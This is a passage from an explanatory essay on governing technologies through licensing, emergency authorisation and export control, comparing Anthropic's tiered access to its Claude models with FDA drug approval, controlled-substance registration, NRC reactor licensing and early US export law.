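# Licensing, Emergency Authorisation and Export Control: Governing Advanced Technologies by Controlling Access

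## Controlling access and setting rules for design: how the two differ

Access control means requiring people to get permission before they obtain, use, sell or transfer a technology. Governments have applied it for decades to medicines, nuclear reactors, weapons and goods with military uses, and since 2022 the United States has applied it to advanced chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI). The main alternative is the design rule, a standing requirement for how a technology is built, tested or labelled, which anyone may meet without asking permission. Many technologies are subject to both.

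A product launch in November 2026 illustrates both approaches. On 9 November, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two share the same underlying model and cost the same.

Fable is open to all users, with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, the fields where Anthropic most fears misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send requests that trigger the cybersecurity safeguard to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and those that trigger the biology safeguard to Opus 5. When Anthropic launched the first Fable in June, it reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless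 requests.

Mythos is for people who need what those safeguards hold back. Biomedical researchers and security professionals have to apply for access, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms of the three-level scheme for security professionals. The company checks who applicants are and what they do, then loosens the safeguards accordingly. It alters Fable and lets everyone use it, but leaves more of the capability in Mythos and checks the customer. Anthropic designed both arrangements itself, but they closely resemble things that governments do by law.

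Cars are an everyday example of the difference. In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that a new model meets federal safety standards, such as those for brakes, seat belts and airbags, and then sell it. The regulator tests some cars after they reach the market and can order a recall. But a driver must pass a test and hold a licence before taking the car onto a public road, and driving without a licence is an offence even for someone who drives perfectly.

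### The instruments

Under a design rule the state publishes a requirement, anyone who meets it may proceed, and officials look for violations afterwards.

A licence is permission that an authority gives a named holder in advance to carry out a stated activity under certain conditions, where acting without that permission is unlawful. Anthropic's scheme is access control but not a licence, because a customer who evaded it would breach the company's terms rather than a licensing law. When an authority licenses a product based on evidence from tests that the applicant must run, this is usually called approval regulation. Prescription drugs are the standard example.

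Governments can use emergency powers to open or close access. An emergency authorisation is temporary permission, granted on weaker evidence than usual because an official has declared an emergency. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached Americans this way in December 2020. An emergency restriction is a temporary order, justified by urgency, that closes existing access, as the US government did in June 2026 with the predecessors of the two Claude models above.

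An export control is a rule requiring a licence before an item or knowledge goes to certain countries, persons or uses. The American rules cover more than the word "export" suggests. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a Commerce Department list of more than 3,000 items, a separate list of companies and individuals, and "catch-all" provisions that apply to almost any item if the exporter has reason to suspect it will help make, for example, a missile or a chemical weapon. Showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export (a "deemed export"). Software that its maker has published without restriction generally falls outside the system.

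### Where the law draws the line

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how most US federal agencies work, defines rules and licences separately. Section 551 of title 5 of the US Code, in the National Archives' copy of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, defines a rule as an agency statement of "future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. It defines a licence as any permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter, membership, exemption "or other form of permission". Agencies make rules through a process called rule making, but they grant or refuse licences through adjudication, which decides a particular case and results in an order.

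In the same section, Congress put the requirement of a licence among an agency's "sanctions", alongside fines and the seizure of property, and the grant of a licence under "relief", alongside grants of money. An agency therefore takes something from a person when it demands a licence and gives something when it issues one. A design rule may restrict people just as heavily, but the agency has nothing to grant afterwards.

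Section 558, also in the National Archives' copy, requires an agency to decide a licence application within a reasonable time. Before withdrawing a licence, the agency must normally give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to put things right, though it may skip both if the holder acted wilfully or if public health, interest or safety requires it. A holder who applies for renewal in time keeps a licence for a continuing activity until the agency decides. These rules are not universal even within the United States, where Congress has exempted export licensing from nearly all of them.

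German administrative law also draws a distinction within licensing. Some bans exist only so that an authority can check people before they start. Lawyers call this a preventive ban with a reservation of permission (*präventives Verbot mit Erlaubnisvorbehalt*), and the building permit is the standard example. The legislature does not object to building itself, so an owner whose plans comply with the law has a right to the permit, and an official who refuses it for another reason will lose in court. Schreiber's *Das Regelungsmodell der Genehmigung im integrierten Umweltschutz* examines how the doctrine applies to industrial pollution permits under a 1996 European directive.

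The legislature imposes other bans because it disapproves of the activity itself, and exceptions are meant to be rare and at the authority's discretion. The German name for this is a repressive ban with a reservation of exemption. The usual example is weapons of war. Anyone who wants to move them across the country needs a permit, and FIM-Portal's *Genehmigung nach dem Gesetz über die Kontrolle von Kriegswaffen Erteilung für Beförderung*, an official description of the procedure, states that applicants have no entitlement to one.

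A German company that wants to send a tank abroad faces both kinds of ban. It needs a war weapons permit, to which it has no right, and an export licence under ordinary foreign trade law. Foreign trade law starts from the freedom to trade, and the authority must grant the licence if the shipment would not appreciably endanger what the law protects. Civilian weapons law also contains both kinds of ban. The Weapons Act, in the text published by the Deutscher Schützenbund, the national shooting federation, has a list that names weapons that need a permit in one part and forbidden weapons in another, though the federal criminal police can make exceptions for the forbidden ones.

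American law has no general doctrine of this kind. Its closest terms come from handgun carry permits. In a "shall issue" state, the authority must grant a permit to anyone who meets the listed conditions, whereas in a "may issue" state it could refuse an applicant who met them all but showed no special need. The Supreme Court struck down New York's "may issue" system in 2022.

### Is a licence simply one kind of regulation?

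Much of the theory of regulation treats these distinctions as secondary. In *Regulation and Its Reform* (1982), Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, listed "individualized screening" as one of the regulator's standard methods, alongside standard-setting and price control. Anthony Ogus, a British scholar of law and economics, ranked the methods in *Regulation* (1994) by how far the state intervenes, from duties to disclose information, through standards, to "prior approval". On this view, a licence is a standard that officials check early. Checking early costs more than checking late because officials must examine everybody, not only the suspicious cases, but it may be worth the expense where a mistake would be serious or irreversible.

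European countries, unlike the United States, require a public authority to approve each type of car before its maker may sell it. European and American requirements for brakes, seat belts and crash tests cover much the same things. In Europe, a manufacturer that meets the requirements has a right to approval. The European system therefore seems to be no more than a set of design rules with an inspection before sale.

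The American statute does not clearly separate the two either. Section 551 defines a rule to include statements of "particular applicability", so a rule can concern a single company. The definition also covers the approval of future prices, which closely resembles permission. The definition of a licence includes mere registration.

Despite the objection, the two still differ in their default, meaning what happens if the authority does not act. A change in US law on industrial chemicals comes close to an experiment on this difference. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the maker of a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency 90 days before starting production, and could go ahead if the agency took no action in that time. In 2016 Congress kept the notice and the 90-day period but required the maker to wait until the agency had made a finding on the risk. The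 Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, reported in 2023 that the agency had since typically completed fewer than a tenth of these reviews on time. Under the 2016 rule, an overdue review holds up production of even a safe chemical, whereas previously a chemical could reach the market before the agency had finished examining it.

An agency can be stricter or milder by small steps, but if it doesn't respond to an application, the activity either can go ahead or it can't. Under a design rule, the official must find and prove a violation while the business carries on, whereas under a licence the business must persuade the official before it can go ahead. Section 551 counts an agency's failure to act as agency action, so an American applicant can sometimes sue over a long delay, but a court will usually order the agency to make a decision rather than grant the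 licence.

The authority's freedom to refuse matters nearly as much. If the criteria are public and everyone who meets them has a right to the permit, a licence amounts to a design rule with a wait for approval, and Breyer and Ogus describe it well. They describe the German war weapons permit less well, because no applicant gains a right to it by meeting the criteria. The difference between access control and design rules seems to be one of degree in how heavily they burden people and one of kind in who bears the consequences when officials do not act, and the authority's discretion to refuse sets the two further apart.

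### Mixed cases

Most working systems combine access control with design rules, commonly by writing the rules into the conditions of a licence. Under Anthropic's scheme, for example, an organisation that wants Mythos for defensive security work must attest, among other things, that it replaces the digital keys to its account at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it must use log-in methods that resist phishing. These are ordinary security standards that any firm could adopt without permission, but Anthropic makes them conditions of access.

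A product's design can also replace checks on its users. In August 2026, Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5, an earlier version of the model, into its own product, Claude Security, and announced that Mythos 5 would soon appear in partners' defensive tools (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Firms need separate approval for each such tool they want to build. For now, Anthropic accepts applications only for tools whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output, so the customers do not need approval themselves.

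Fable's safeguards control access in a sense, since they determine request by request what a user may have. But they are a matter of design, because they run the same automatic test on everyone and nobody has to apply for permission. Conversely, some permissions work like design rules. Germany has some general permits for weapons of war, which cover defined cases without an individual application, and the US Commerce Department publishes "licence exceptions" for many exports. In both cases, an exporter who fits the description can go ahead.

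### Eight questions for comparing instruments

The labels mislead so often that it is safer to describe an instrument by how it works. The eight questions below do that, using access to Mythos for security work as the example. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, put three of them to both AI companies and governments: who sets the levels of access, what published criteria they use, and what recourse people have if they are denied access.

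1. What triggers the need for permission: the item, the person, the destination or the use? For Mythos it is a mixture of person and use. Reviewing one's own code for flaws needs no approval, and the ordinary models will do it. Writing the tools of an attack, even for an authorised test, does need approval.

2. Who decides? It may be an expert agency, a minister, a court or a private company. Anthropic handles the two lower levels itself. It reviews applications for the highest, which covers tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, in collaboration with the US government.

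3. What is the default? A Mythos applicant who hears nothing has no access. The target for a reply is two days at the defensive level and two weeks at the level for offensive testing, where high demand has caused delays, and the highest level has no target at all. The applicant can go on using the generally available models in the meantime.

4. Who must prove what, and to what standard? In US licensing the applicant generally has to prove eligibility, as USLegal's *Licensing by Administrative Agencies* notes. An in-house team that wants Mythos for offensive testing must document its employer's security programme and then show professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. Anthropic adds that matching the description does not guarantee approval, so the standard of proof stays open.

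5. How long does the permission last, and on what conditions? At the two upper levels Anthropic caps the number of users, at 75 and 25. In its developer console, an organisation that exceeds its cap loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Users must normally let the company retain their data so that it can watch for misuse.

6. Are the criteria public, and does the authority give reasons? RUSI draws the contrast between the European Union, whose AI Office may demand access to models under published articles of a statute, and the United States, where a presidential order of June 2026 relied on a classified threshold. Anthropic publishes the evidence it wants from applicants, and makes no promise of reasons if it turns them down.

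7. Can a refused applicant appeal, and to whom? The terms of the Mythos scheme mention no appeal. They allow a new application after seven days.

8. Who can withdraw the permission, on what grounds and with how much warning? A US federal agency normally owes the holder notice and a chance to comply. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

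Judged by the same questions, a public authority that issues driving licences does better than the company at giving reasons, allowing appeals and handling withdrawal. This is roughly what one would expect, because a state that forbids people to drive without its permission owes them more than a company owes the people it declines to sell to.

### A gatekeeper's choice

The questions describe a gate without explaining when the gatekeeper should open it. The simplest model needs three quantities. Let B be the benefit if the use turns out to be safe, H the harm if it does not, and p the probability that it is safe. Refusing yields zero. Permitting yields B with probability p and costs H with probability 1 − p, so it is the better choice when

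pB − (1 − p)H > 0, which rearranges to p > H / (B + H).

Suppose, for illustration, that B = 10 and H = 90. The threshold is then 90/100, so the gatekeeper should permit the use only if it is more than 90% likely to be safe. If B rises to 90 and H stays the same, the threshold falls to 90/180, or 50%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

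Suppose the first pair of numbers describes a new medicine in an ordinary year and the second describes the same medicine in an epidemic, when a treatment that works brings nine times the benefit. At p = 0.7, the gatekeeper should refuse the medicine in the ordinary year (the expected value is 7 − 27 = −20) and permit it in the epidemic (63 − 27 = 36), even though the evidence is the same. This is the reasoning behind an emergency authorisation. In an emergency restriction, the gatekeeper moves from permitting to refusing because new information lowers p or raises H.

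Real gatekeepers may not weigh B and H as the public would, because the victims of a bad approval can be identified and can sue, while most of the people a refused product would have helped never find out. If B and H are both 90, an official who counts benefits at half their value will use a threshold of 90/135, about 0.67, and will refuse some products that the public would be better off having.

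The model doesn't specify what p is a probability about. For a medicine, p depends mainly on the product, so one decision can apply to everyone, whereas for a driving licence it depends on the applicant. For an AI model it depends on both, which is why Anthropic could sell one model in two ways. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that 100 people want to use a product and 85 of them are safe, with B = 10 for each safe user and H = 90 for each unsafe one. Admitting everyone gives 850 − 1,350 = −500, so a gatekeeper who had to admit everyone or no one would keep the product off the market.

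Safeguards might cut the benefit from each safe user to 8 and the harm from each unsafe user to 20. This lowers the threshold to about 0.71, and admitting all 100 users then yields 680 − 300 = 380. The gatekeeper could instead leave the product unchanged and check the users. If the checks let in 80 of the safe applicants and 2 of the unsafe ones, the result is 800 − 180 = 620 before the cost of checking. At 3 per applicant, that cost reduces the total to 320, which is less than the safeguards yield. A company or a government can more easily afford to vet a few thousand security professionals than everyone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

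All of these calculations hold only if a refusal stops the applicant from getting the same thing elsewhere. If half of the unsafe applicants would get it elsewhere after a refusal, permission adds an expected harm of 45 instead of 90, and with B = 10 the threshold drops from 0.9 to about 0.82.

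## 1938 to 1970: licences for drugs and nuclear reactors

The US federal government began regulating most medicines in 1906 but did not make companies ask permission to sell new ones until 1938. The exceptions were vaccines, serums and antitoxins, whose makers had needed a federal licence since 1902. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 imposed design rules. A drug sold under a name in the official pharmacopoeia had to match the listed strength and purity or state the difference on its label, and labels had to declare alcohol, opium, cocaine and several other ingredients. A company could sell a useless or dangerous remedy if the label was accurate. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that a false promise of a cure did not count as misbranding. Congress banned such promises the following year, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to defraud.

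In the autumn of 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial medicine that its maker had dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous industrial solvent. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that the medicine contained alcohol, which it did not.

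### Sixty days to object

In the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), Congress kept the design rules, including a duty to print adequate directions and warnings on the label, and also required the maker of a new drug to file an application with the results of its safety tests before selling it. If the FDA did nothing, the application took effect on the sixtieth day and the company could start selling. The agency could extend the period to 180 days, and it could refuse a drug after a hearing, but it had to act before the time ran out. According to *Part III*, a chapter of the FDA's official history, companies had filed 13,000 applications by 1962, or more than ten a week.

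Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, showed how much depended on that official. The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960, three years after it went on sale in West Germany. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the FDA the month before and thought the safety data thin. Before each 60-day period expired, she told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the period. She had still not approved the drug in November 1961, when a German doctor linked it to babies born with malformed limbs. Merrell withdrew its application the following March. Worldwide, thalidomide injured some 10,000 children.

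The old law had therefore kept the drug off the American market, as the economist Sam Peltzman pointed out in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). But it had worked because one reviewer repeatedly objected in time. A colleague who was ill or overworked could have let the drug through by doing nothing. Merrell had also given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors for "investigational" use, which the law barely regulated, and some of their patients had babies who were harmed by the drug.

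### What Congress changed in 1962

Congress passed the *Drug Amendments of 1962* unanimously, according to FDA Consumer's *The Story Of The Laws Behind The Labels* (1981). The amendments grew out of hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding since 1959 on the high prices of new drugs of doubtful value. Peltzman doubted that Congress would have acted on the hearings without thalidomide. The best-known provision, which required proof that a drug works, addressed Kefauver's complaint rather than the problem with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative.

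The change that bears more directly on thalidomide is that, since 1962, nobody may sell a new drug across state lines until the government has approved it. The law still gives the agency 180 days to approve the application or offer the applicant a hearing, but if it does neither, the drug stays off the market. The two sides may also agree to extend the deadline, and the applicant has good reason to do so, because the alternative is usually a hearing against the agency whose approval it needs. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, a 1978 study by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, reports that average approval time rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, more than four times the statutory period.

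The 1938 Act required companies to show that a drug was safe, and the FDA could refuse an application that did not do so adequately. Since 1962 the agency must also refuse a drug if there is no "substantial evidence" that it does what its label claims. Congress defined such evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the claimed effect. A new drug is judged against its label, so it does not have to be better than older drugs. The agency must approve a drug if none of the six listed grounds for refusal applies. In the German terms introduced earlier, this is a preventive ban, but its criteria leave a great deal to judgement.

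Congress also added controls on human trials, which come before approval. Before testing a drug on people, a company may have to submit its animal results and obtain signed undertakings from the doctors who will run the trial. Those doctors must get their patients' consent, although the 1962 text let them proceed without it if they thought getting it was not feasible or was against the patient's interests. The agency can withdraw an approval after notice and a hearing, but only the cabinet secretary personally may suspend one immediately, for an "imminent hazard" to public health. A company that loses has 60 days to appeal to a federal court.

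The new standard also applied to drugs already on sale. Congress treated them as approved, but the FDA had the National Academy of Sciences examine whether they worked. In 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court considered a case about one such group, capsules of a citrus-skin extract that a company had recommended for ailments from bleeding to ulcerative colitis. By 1984 the FDA had found just over 1,000 of about 3,400 older products ineffective.

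### From the product to the person

A drug approved for sale is still subject to separate rules on who may have it. Within two months of the 1938 Act, the FDA had decided that some drugs, such as the sulfas, needed a prescription because no label could make them safe for patients to use unaided. Congress wrote the distinction between prescription and over-the-counter drugs into law in the Durham-Humphrey Amendment of 1951. The FDA now approves a prescription drug once, and doctors licensed by the states decide, patient by patient, who may have it. Doctors may also prescribe an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has never reviewed, which is known as "off-label" use.

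This system failed to prevent widespread illegal sales of stimulants and sedatives. From the 1940s to the 1960s, illegal sales of amphetamines and barbiturates took more of the FDA's effort than all other drug problems combined, and some of its inspectors posed as truck drivers to catch the sellers. In 1962 Congress made drug producers register with the government, so inspectors knew where the factories were, but they couldn't refuse anyone registration.

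The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 required nearly everyone in the supply chain to hold a licence. It sorts drugs into five schedules by their potential for abuse, their accepted medical use and how much dependence they cause. Heroin is in Schedule I, with no accepted use, and morphine is in Schedule II. For morphine, the manufacturer, wholesaler, pharmacy and prescribing doctor must each register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), to which the Attorney General has delegated the work, while the patient needs only a prescription. Sales between firms require a special order form, and registrants keep records that inspectors can check against each other.

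The government also limits total production of Schedule I and II substances. Each year it estimates how much will be needed for medicine, research and export, sets a national production quota for each substance and divides it among the registered manufacturers. After moving amphetamines into Schedule II in 1971, officials used the quotas to cut production sharply. But because the quotas depend on these estimates, they can also permit large increases. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2019 that the DEA had raised the oxycodone quota by more than 400% between 2002 and 2013, while opioid deaths were rising.

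### Reactors: from state monopoly to private licence

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the federal government owned all nuclear reactors and the material that could fuel them, and information on the subject was secret from the moment anyone produced it. The Act of 1954 let private companies build and own reactors under licence, though the government kept ownership of the fuel for another decade. Licensing thus gave power companies access to a technology that the law had closed to them, whereas in 1938 it had restricted drug companies that were previously free to sell. Britain and France relied on state-owned utilities, rather than private licensees, to build their nuclear power stations.

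The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate the nuclear industry. In 1956 its own committee of reactor experts advised that there was too little information to show that a proposed reactor near Detroit could run safely. The Commission granted a construction permit anyway. Trade unions sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit because the company would still have to prove safety before operating the reactor. The reactor later got its operating licence, and part of its fuel melted in 1966, without serious harm to the public. In 1974 Congress gave the licensing work to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

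### A reactor licence, step by step

A company applying for a reactor licence submits a safety analysis, which sets out the design, the accidents the reactor must withstand, the earthquakes and floods to expect at the site, and the company's competence and finances. On the traditional route, the company first applies for a construction permit and later for an operating licence. Since 1989 it has also been able to apply for a combined licence covering both. In March 2026 the NRC completed another route, Part 53, for reactors of any type. The NRC explained that the older rules were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so builders of other types had to seek exemptions.

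NRC staff check that the application is complete and then begin the technical review. They question the designers, often for many months, and write a safety evaluation. A separate team assesses the environmental effects. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of independent experts, has traditionally also reviewed the application and given its advice in public.

Two kinds of hearing follow. In the first, a neighbour, a state or a campaign group with a stake in the outcome can file specific objections, called contentions. A panel of judges, usually a lawyer and two technical experts, hears evidence and rules on them. The Atomic Energy Act requires the second kind for a new reactor even when nobody objects. According to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC could hold mandatory hearings sooner* (2026), this second hearing traditionally served to confirm that the staff's review had been adequate.

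A reactor licence sets conditions, including limits on temperature and pressure and a list of safety equipment that must be working before the reactor may run. The owner needs a licence amendment to change them. NRC inspectors work full-time at each operating plant. The agency can revoke a licence for a false statement in the application, a breach of conditions, or new facts that would have justified refusing the original application, but it usually takes less severe action. In 1987, for example, it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and allowed a restart two years later.

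### The deadlines of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. It also called for fixed deadlines of 18 months for a final decision on a new reactor and 12 months for a decision on continuing to operate an existing one. The NRC adopted the same figures for its review schedules but applies them to a shorter period. Under the order, the period runs from the first required step to the final decision. The NRC counts from when staff have accepted the application to when they finish the safety evaluation, which leaves out any later hearing or vote. The NRC has left deadlines for final decisions to a future rule.

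If the NRC is late, the company still cannot build, so none of this restores the 1938 default. The pressure on the agency is financial, because it charges applicants for its reviewers' hours and the total bill now has a fixed cap.

Most of the other reforms shorten or move a step in the procedure:

- In June 2026 the NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) set out a new approach to the hearings that the Act requires even without an objector. The NRC (2026) noted that they had often come near the end of a review, and it now plans to hold them towards the beginning. A hearing held that early can inform the public, but it can hardly check a safety evaluation that staff have not yet written.
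- Contested hearings will start as soon as a panel admits an objection, instead of waiting for the technical review to end. The aim is to finish most within about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).
- A rule announced in November confines the advisory committee largely to safety-significant questions and "truly novel or noteworthy" technology, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reported.
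- Applicants may rely on test data from demonstration reactors of the Energy and War Departments. They must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) gives the details).

These changes do not alter the standard for getting a licence. A pending rule on radiation could change it, because the NRC (2026) is reconsidering the assumption that risk rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose. In March the agency said it was on target to finish all the rules by 23 November, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September, a timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that favours advanced reactors, listed the final radiation rule for 17 February 2027.

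The NRC's early decisions have been faster than its past ones. It renewed the licence of the Robinson plant in under 12 months, its quickest renewal ever, and granted TerraPower, a company developing a sodium-cooled reactor, a construction permit about two years after it applied. The owners of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for combined licences in March 2008 and received them in February 2012. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024. A decision within 18 months would have shortened the sixteen years from application to completion by a little over two years.

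Costs are harder to establish. NuScale, which designs small reactors, has put the cost of getting its first design certified at about $500 million. Most of that went on its own engineering and testing, so a cap on the NRC's fees would have applied only to the smaller part. According to Nuclear Engineering International, NRC officials expect Part 53 to halve application costs at best, but no company has yet taken a reactor through the whole Part 53 process.

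The eight questions from the previous section bring out how much the drug and reactor systems share, and where they differ.

| | New drug | Controlled drug | Power reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | The product and its claimed use | The person or firm handling it | The plant, its site and its owner |
| Who decides? | FDA | DEA | NRC |
| If the authority is silent? | No sale | No handling | No building or operation |
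| Who proves what? | The company: adequate safety tests and substantial evidence of effect | The manufacturer: that registration serves the public interest. Doctors mainly need a state licence | The company: "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection |
| How long does it last? | Until withdrawn | One year for manufacturers, up to three for doctors | Up to 40 years, then renewals of up to 20 |
| Public criteria and reasons? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a published safety evaluation |
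| Appeal? | Hearing, then federal court | Hearing, then federal court | Hearing panel, commissioners, then federal court |
| Withdrawal? | After notice and a hearing, or at once for an imminent hazard | After notice and a hearing, or at once for an imminent danger | After notice, or at once if safety requires it |

### Counting the drugs that never arrived

American companies introduced an average of 41.5 entirely new medicines a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman studied how much of the fall was due to the 1962 law and whether the law made patients better off.

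He first modelled how many drugs would have appeared without the law. Companies, he assumed, want a certain number of drugs on the market, N\*, which depends on how many prescriptions people fill and how much they spend on doctors. If N drugs already exist, the number introduced in a year is

n = k(N\* − N),

where k is the share of the gap that companies close in a year. From 15 years of data up to 1962 he estimated k at about two-thirds. Projected forward, the model gave 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than actually appeared. He attributed the whole difference to the law.

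Having fewer drugs is a loss only if some of the missing ones would have been useful. Peltzman reasoned that patients and doctors eventually learn which drugs don't work, so demand for a bad drug should fall after its first years. He found little such decline before 1962 and concluded that most of the drugs had been worth buying. He estimated that consumers lost $300 to $400 million a year in benefits from missing drugs and about $50 million through weaker price competition, while saving less than $75 million by not buying ineffective ones. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on all American spending on medicines.

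Peltzman checked this against expert opinion, but the evidence is more mixed than his conclusion. The American Medical Association had reviewed 80 of the new drugs from 1960 to 1962, and he classed eight of them as not shown to work, on a deliberately harsh reading. He classed two of the 94 reviewed drugs from 1964 to 1970 that way. The fall from 10% to 2% suggests that the law worked, although it was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Peltzman replied that waste had fallen only in proportion to the benefits. His figures also leave out combinations of existing drugs, which the same experts criticised much more harshly. He warned that his method was inadequate for unusually harmful medicines, such as thalidomide, and for unusually beneficial ones.

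Grabowski and colleagues objected that Peltzman had attributed to the law everything his model could not explain. Companies and doctors might have become more cautious after thalidomide even without the law, safety science had become more expensive, and researchers might have used up the easier discoveries. Because all of this also applied in Britain, where companies did not have to prove effectiveness until 1971, Grabowski's team compared the two countries. Between the start of the 1960s and the years 1966 to 1970, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain.

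They assumed that none of the British decline was due to regulation, and estimated that the American law had multiplied the cost of each new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3. This was more than a third of the total increase. It is better evidence than Peltzman's, and it supports the smaller claim that the law made new drugs much more expensive to develop, but that a large part of the American decline would probably have happened anyway. The comparison does not measure what the extra testing was worth to patients.

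*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, an essay reposted in 2020, goes further and argues that the FDA does more harm than good to health. It also cites off-label prescribing as evidence that medicine manages without the agency's approval. The example is weaker than it looks, because every drug doctors prescribe off-label has already passed the FDA's safety tests for another use.

### Why gatekeepers wait

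Officials are likely to demand more certainty than the harms and benefits alone would justify, because the victims of a bad approval are much easier to identify than those of a delay. When someone dies while the FDA is still reviewing a drug that might have helped them, people usually attribute the death to the disease rather than the delay.

Some waiting is still sensible. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, modelled drug approval as a problem of when to stop learning. Suppose a drug is 92% likely to be safe, with a benefit of 10 if it is and a harm of 90 if it isn't. Approving it now is worth 9.2 − 7.2 = 2. If one more trial would settle the question, the agency could wait and approve the drug only if it is safe, which is worth 9.2 minus whatever patients lose during the delay. With these invented numbers, the agency should wait unless the delay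 would destroy more than 78% of the benefit. Waiting is much less valuable if the agency can easily reverse an approval or would learn little from the next trial.

Reputation affects how the agency weighs possible mistakes. In *Reputation and Power*, his 2010 history of the FDA, Carpenter argued that the agency's power rests on what doctors, companies and politicians believe about its competence and vigilance. Kelsey became a national heroine, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. An agency known for stopping thalidomide can get companies to run trials that no statute spells out. It would lose some of that influence over every later applicant if it approved the next thalidomide, while a needless delay does it little harm. Companies seldom take it to court because they will need its goodwill for their next product. In Pharmaceutical Executive's *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010), Carpenter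 called it a myth that officials were simply collecting power, and said they usually wanted authority when they could see a public health use for it.

The theory also explains why caution varies, since patients who organise can make a delay as visible as a bad approval. In 1988 more than 1,000 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters, demanding faster access to experimental treatments. One speaker quoted in *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation* recalled that officials hadn't realised "they were protecting people to death". By 1992 the agency had a formal route for approving drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit, with further trials to follow. Carpenter found in a 2002 study that drugs were approved faster for diseases with wealthy patient groups and plenty of press coverage. Such pressure counters the bias towards caution, but less so for people with obscure diseases.

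More funding is a more complete remedy for slow reviews. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, in return for target dates for its decisions. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews shortened by 3.3 months for every 100 extra staff. The amount of funding for staff seemed to matter much more than whether it came from industry or Congress.

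Target dates have worked less well. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2011) that officials approved many drugs just before their target dates, and that those drugs later had more safety warnings and withdrawals than others. The NRC's new schedules could produce the same rush, which would take longer to notice because the NRC decides on a handful of reactors a year and serious accidents are rare.

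The people who would benefit from a reactor are also harder to organise than patients, since few of them know which unbuilt power station would have served them. Congress and the President have tried to change what nuclear regulators are accountable for. In January 2025, the NRC revised its mission statement to recognise its role in enabling nuclear technology, while still putting safety and security first. The Atomic Energy Commission had both duties until 1974, when Congress separated them because it doubted that one agency could be trusted with both.

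## 1949 to 1999: how export control became a permanent licensing system

Officials who review an export usually assume the product works and ask who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it, whereas reviewers of a new medicine want to know whether it works.

The American system grew out of two world wars. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 let the President restrict exports in wartime, according to a history by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. In July 1940 Congress temporarily let him control exports in peacetime too. It kept extending this power after 1945 because war-damaged countries were buying American goods that were scarce at home.

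The *Export Control Act of 1949* gave the controls three purposes: to conserve scarce materials, to further foreign policy and to protect national security. The President could prohibit or limit the export of any article, "including technical data", and offenders risked a year in prison. The Act was due to expire on 30 June 1951, but Congress extended it for two decades, then replaced it in 1969 and again in 1979 with laws that had the same three purposes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* describes how the 1979 Act lapsed repeatedly and Presidents used emergency economic powers to keep the licensing system running. The last lapse began in 2001 and ended in 2018, when Congress passed a new statute with no expiry date.

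### CoCom and its successor

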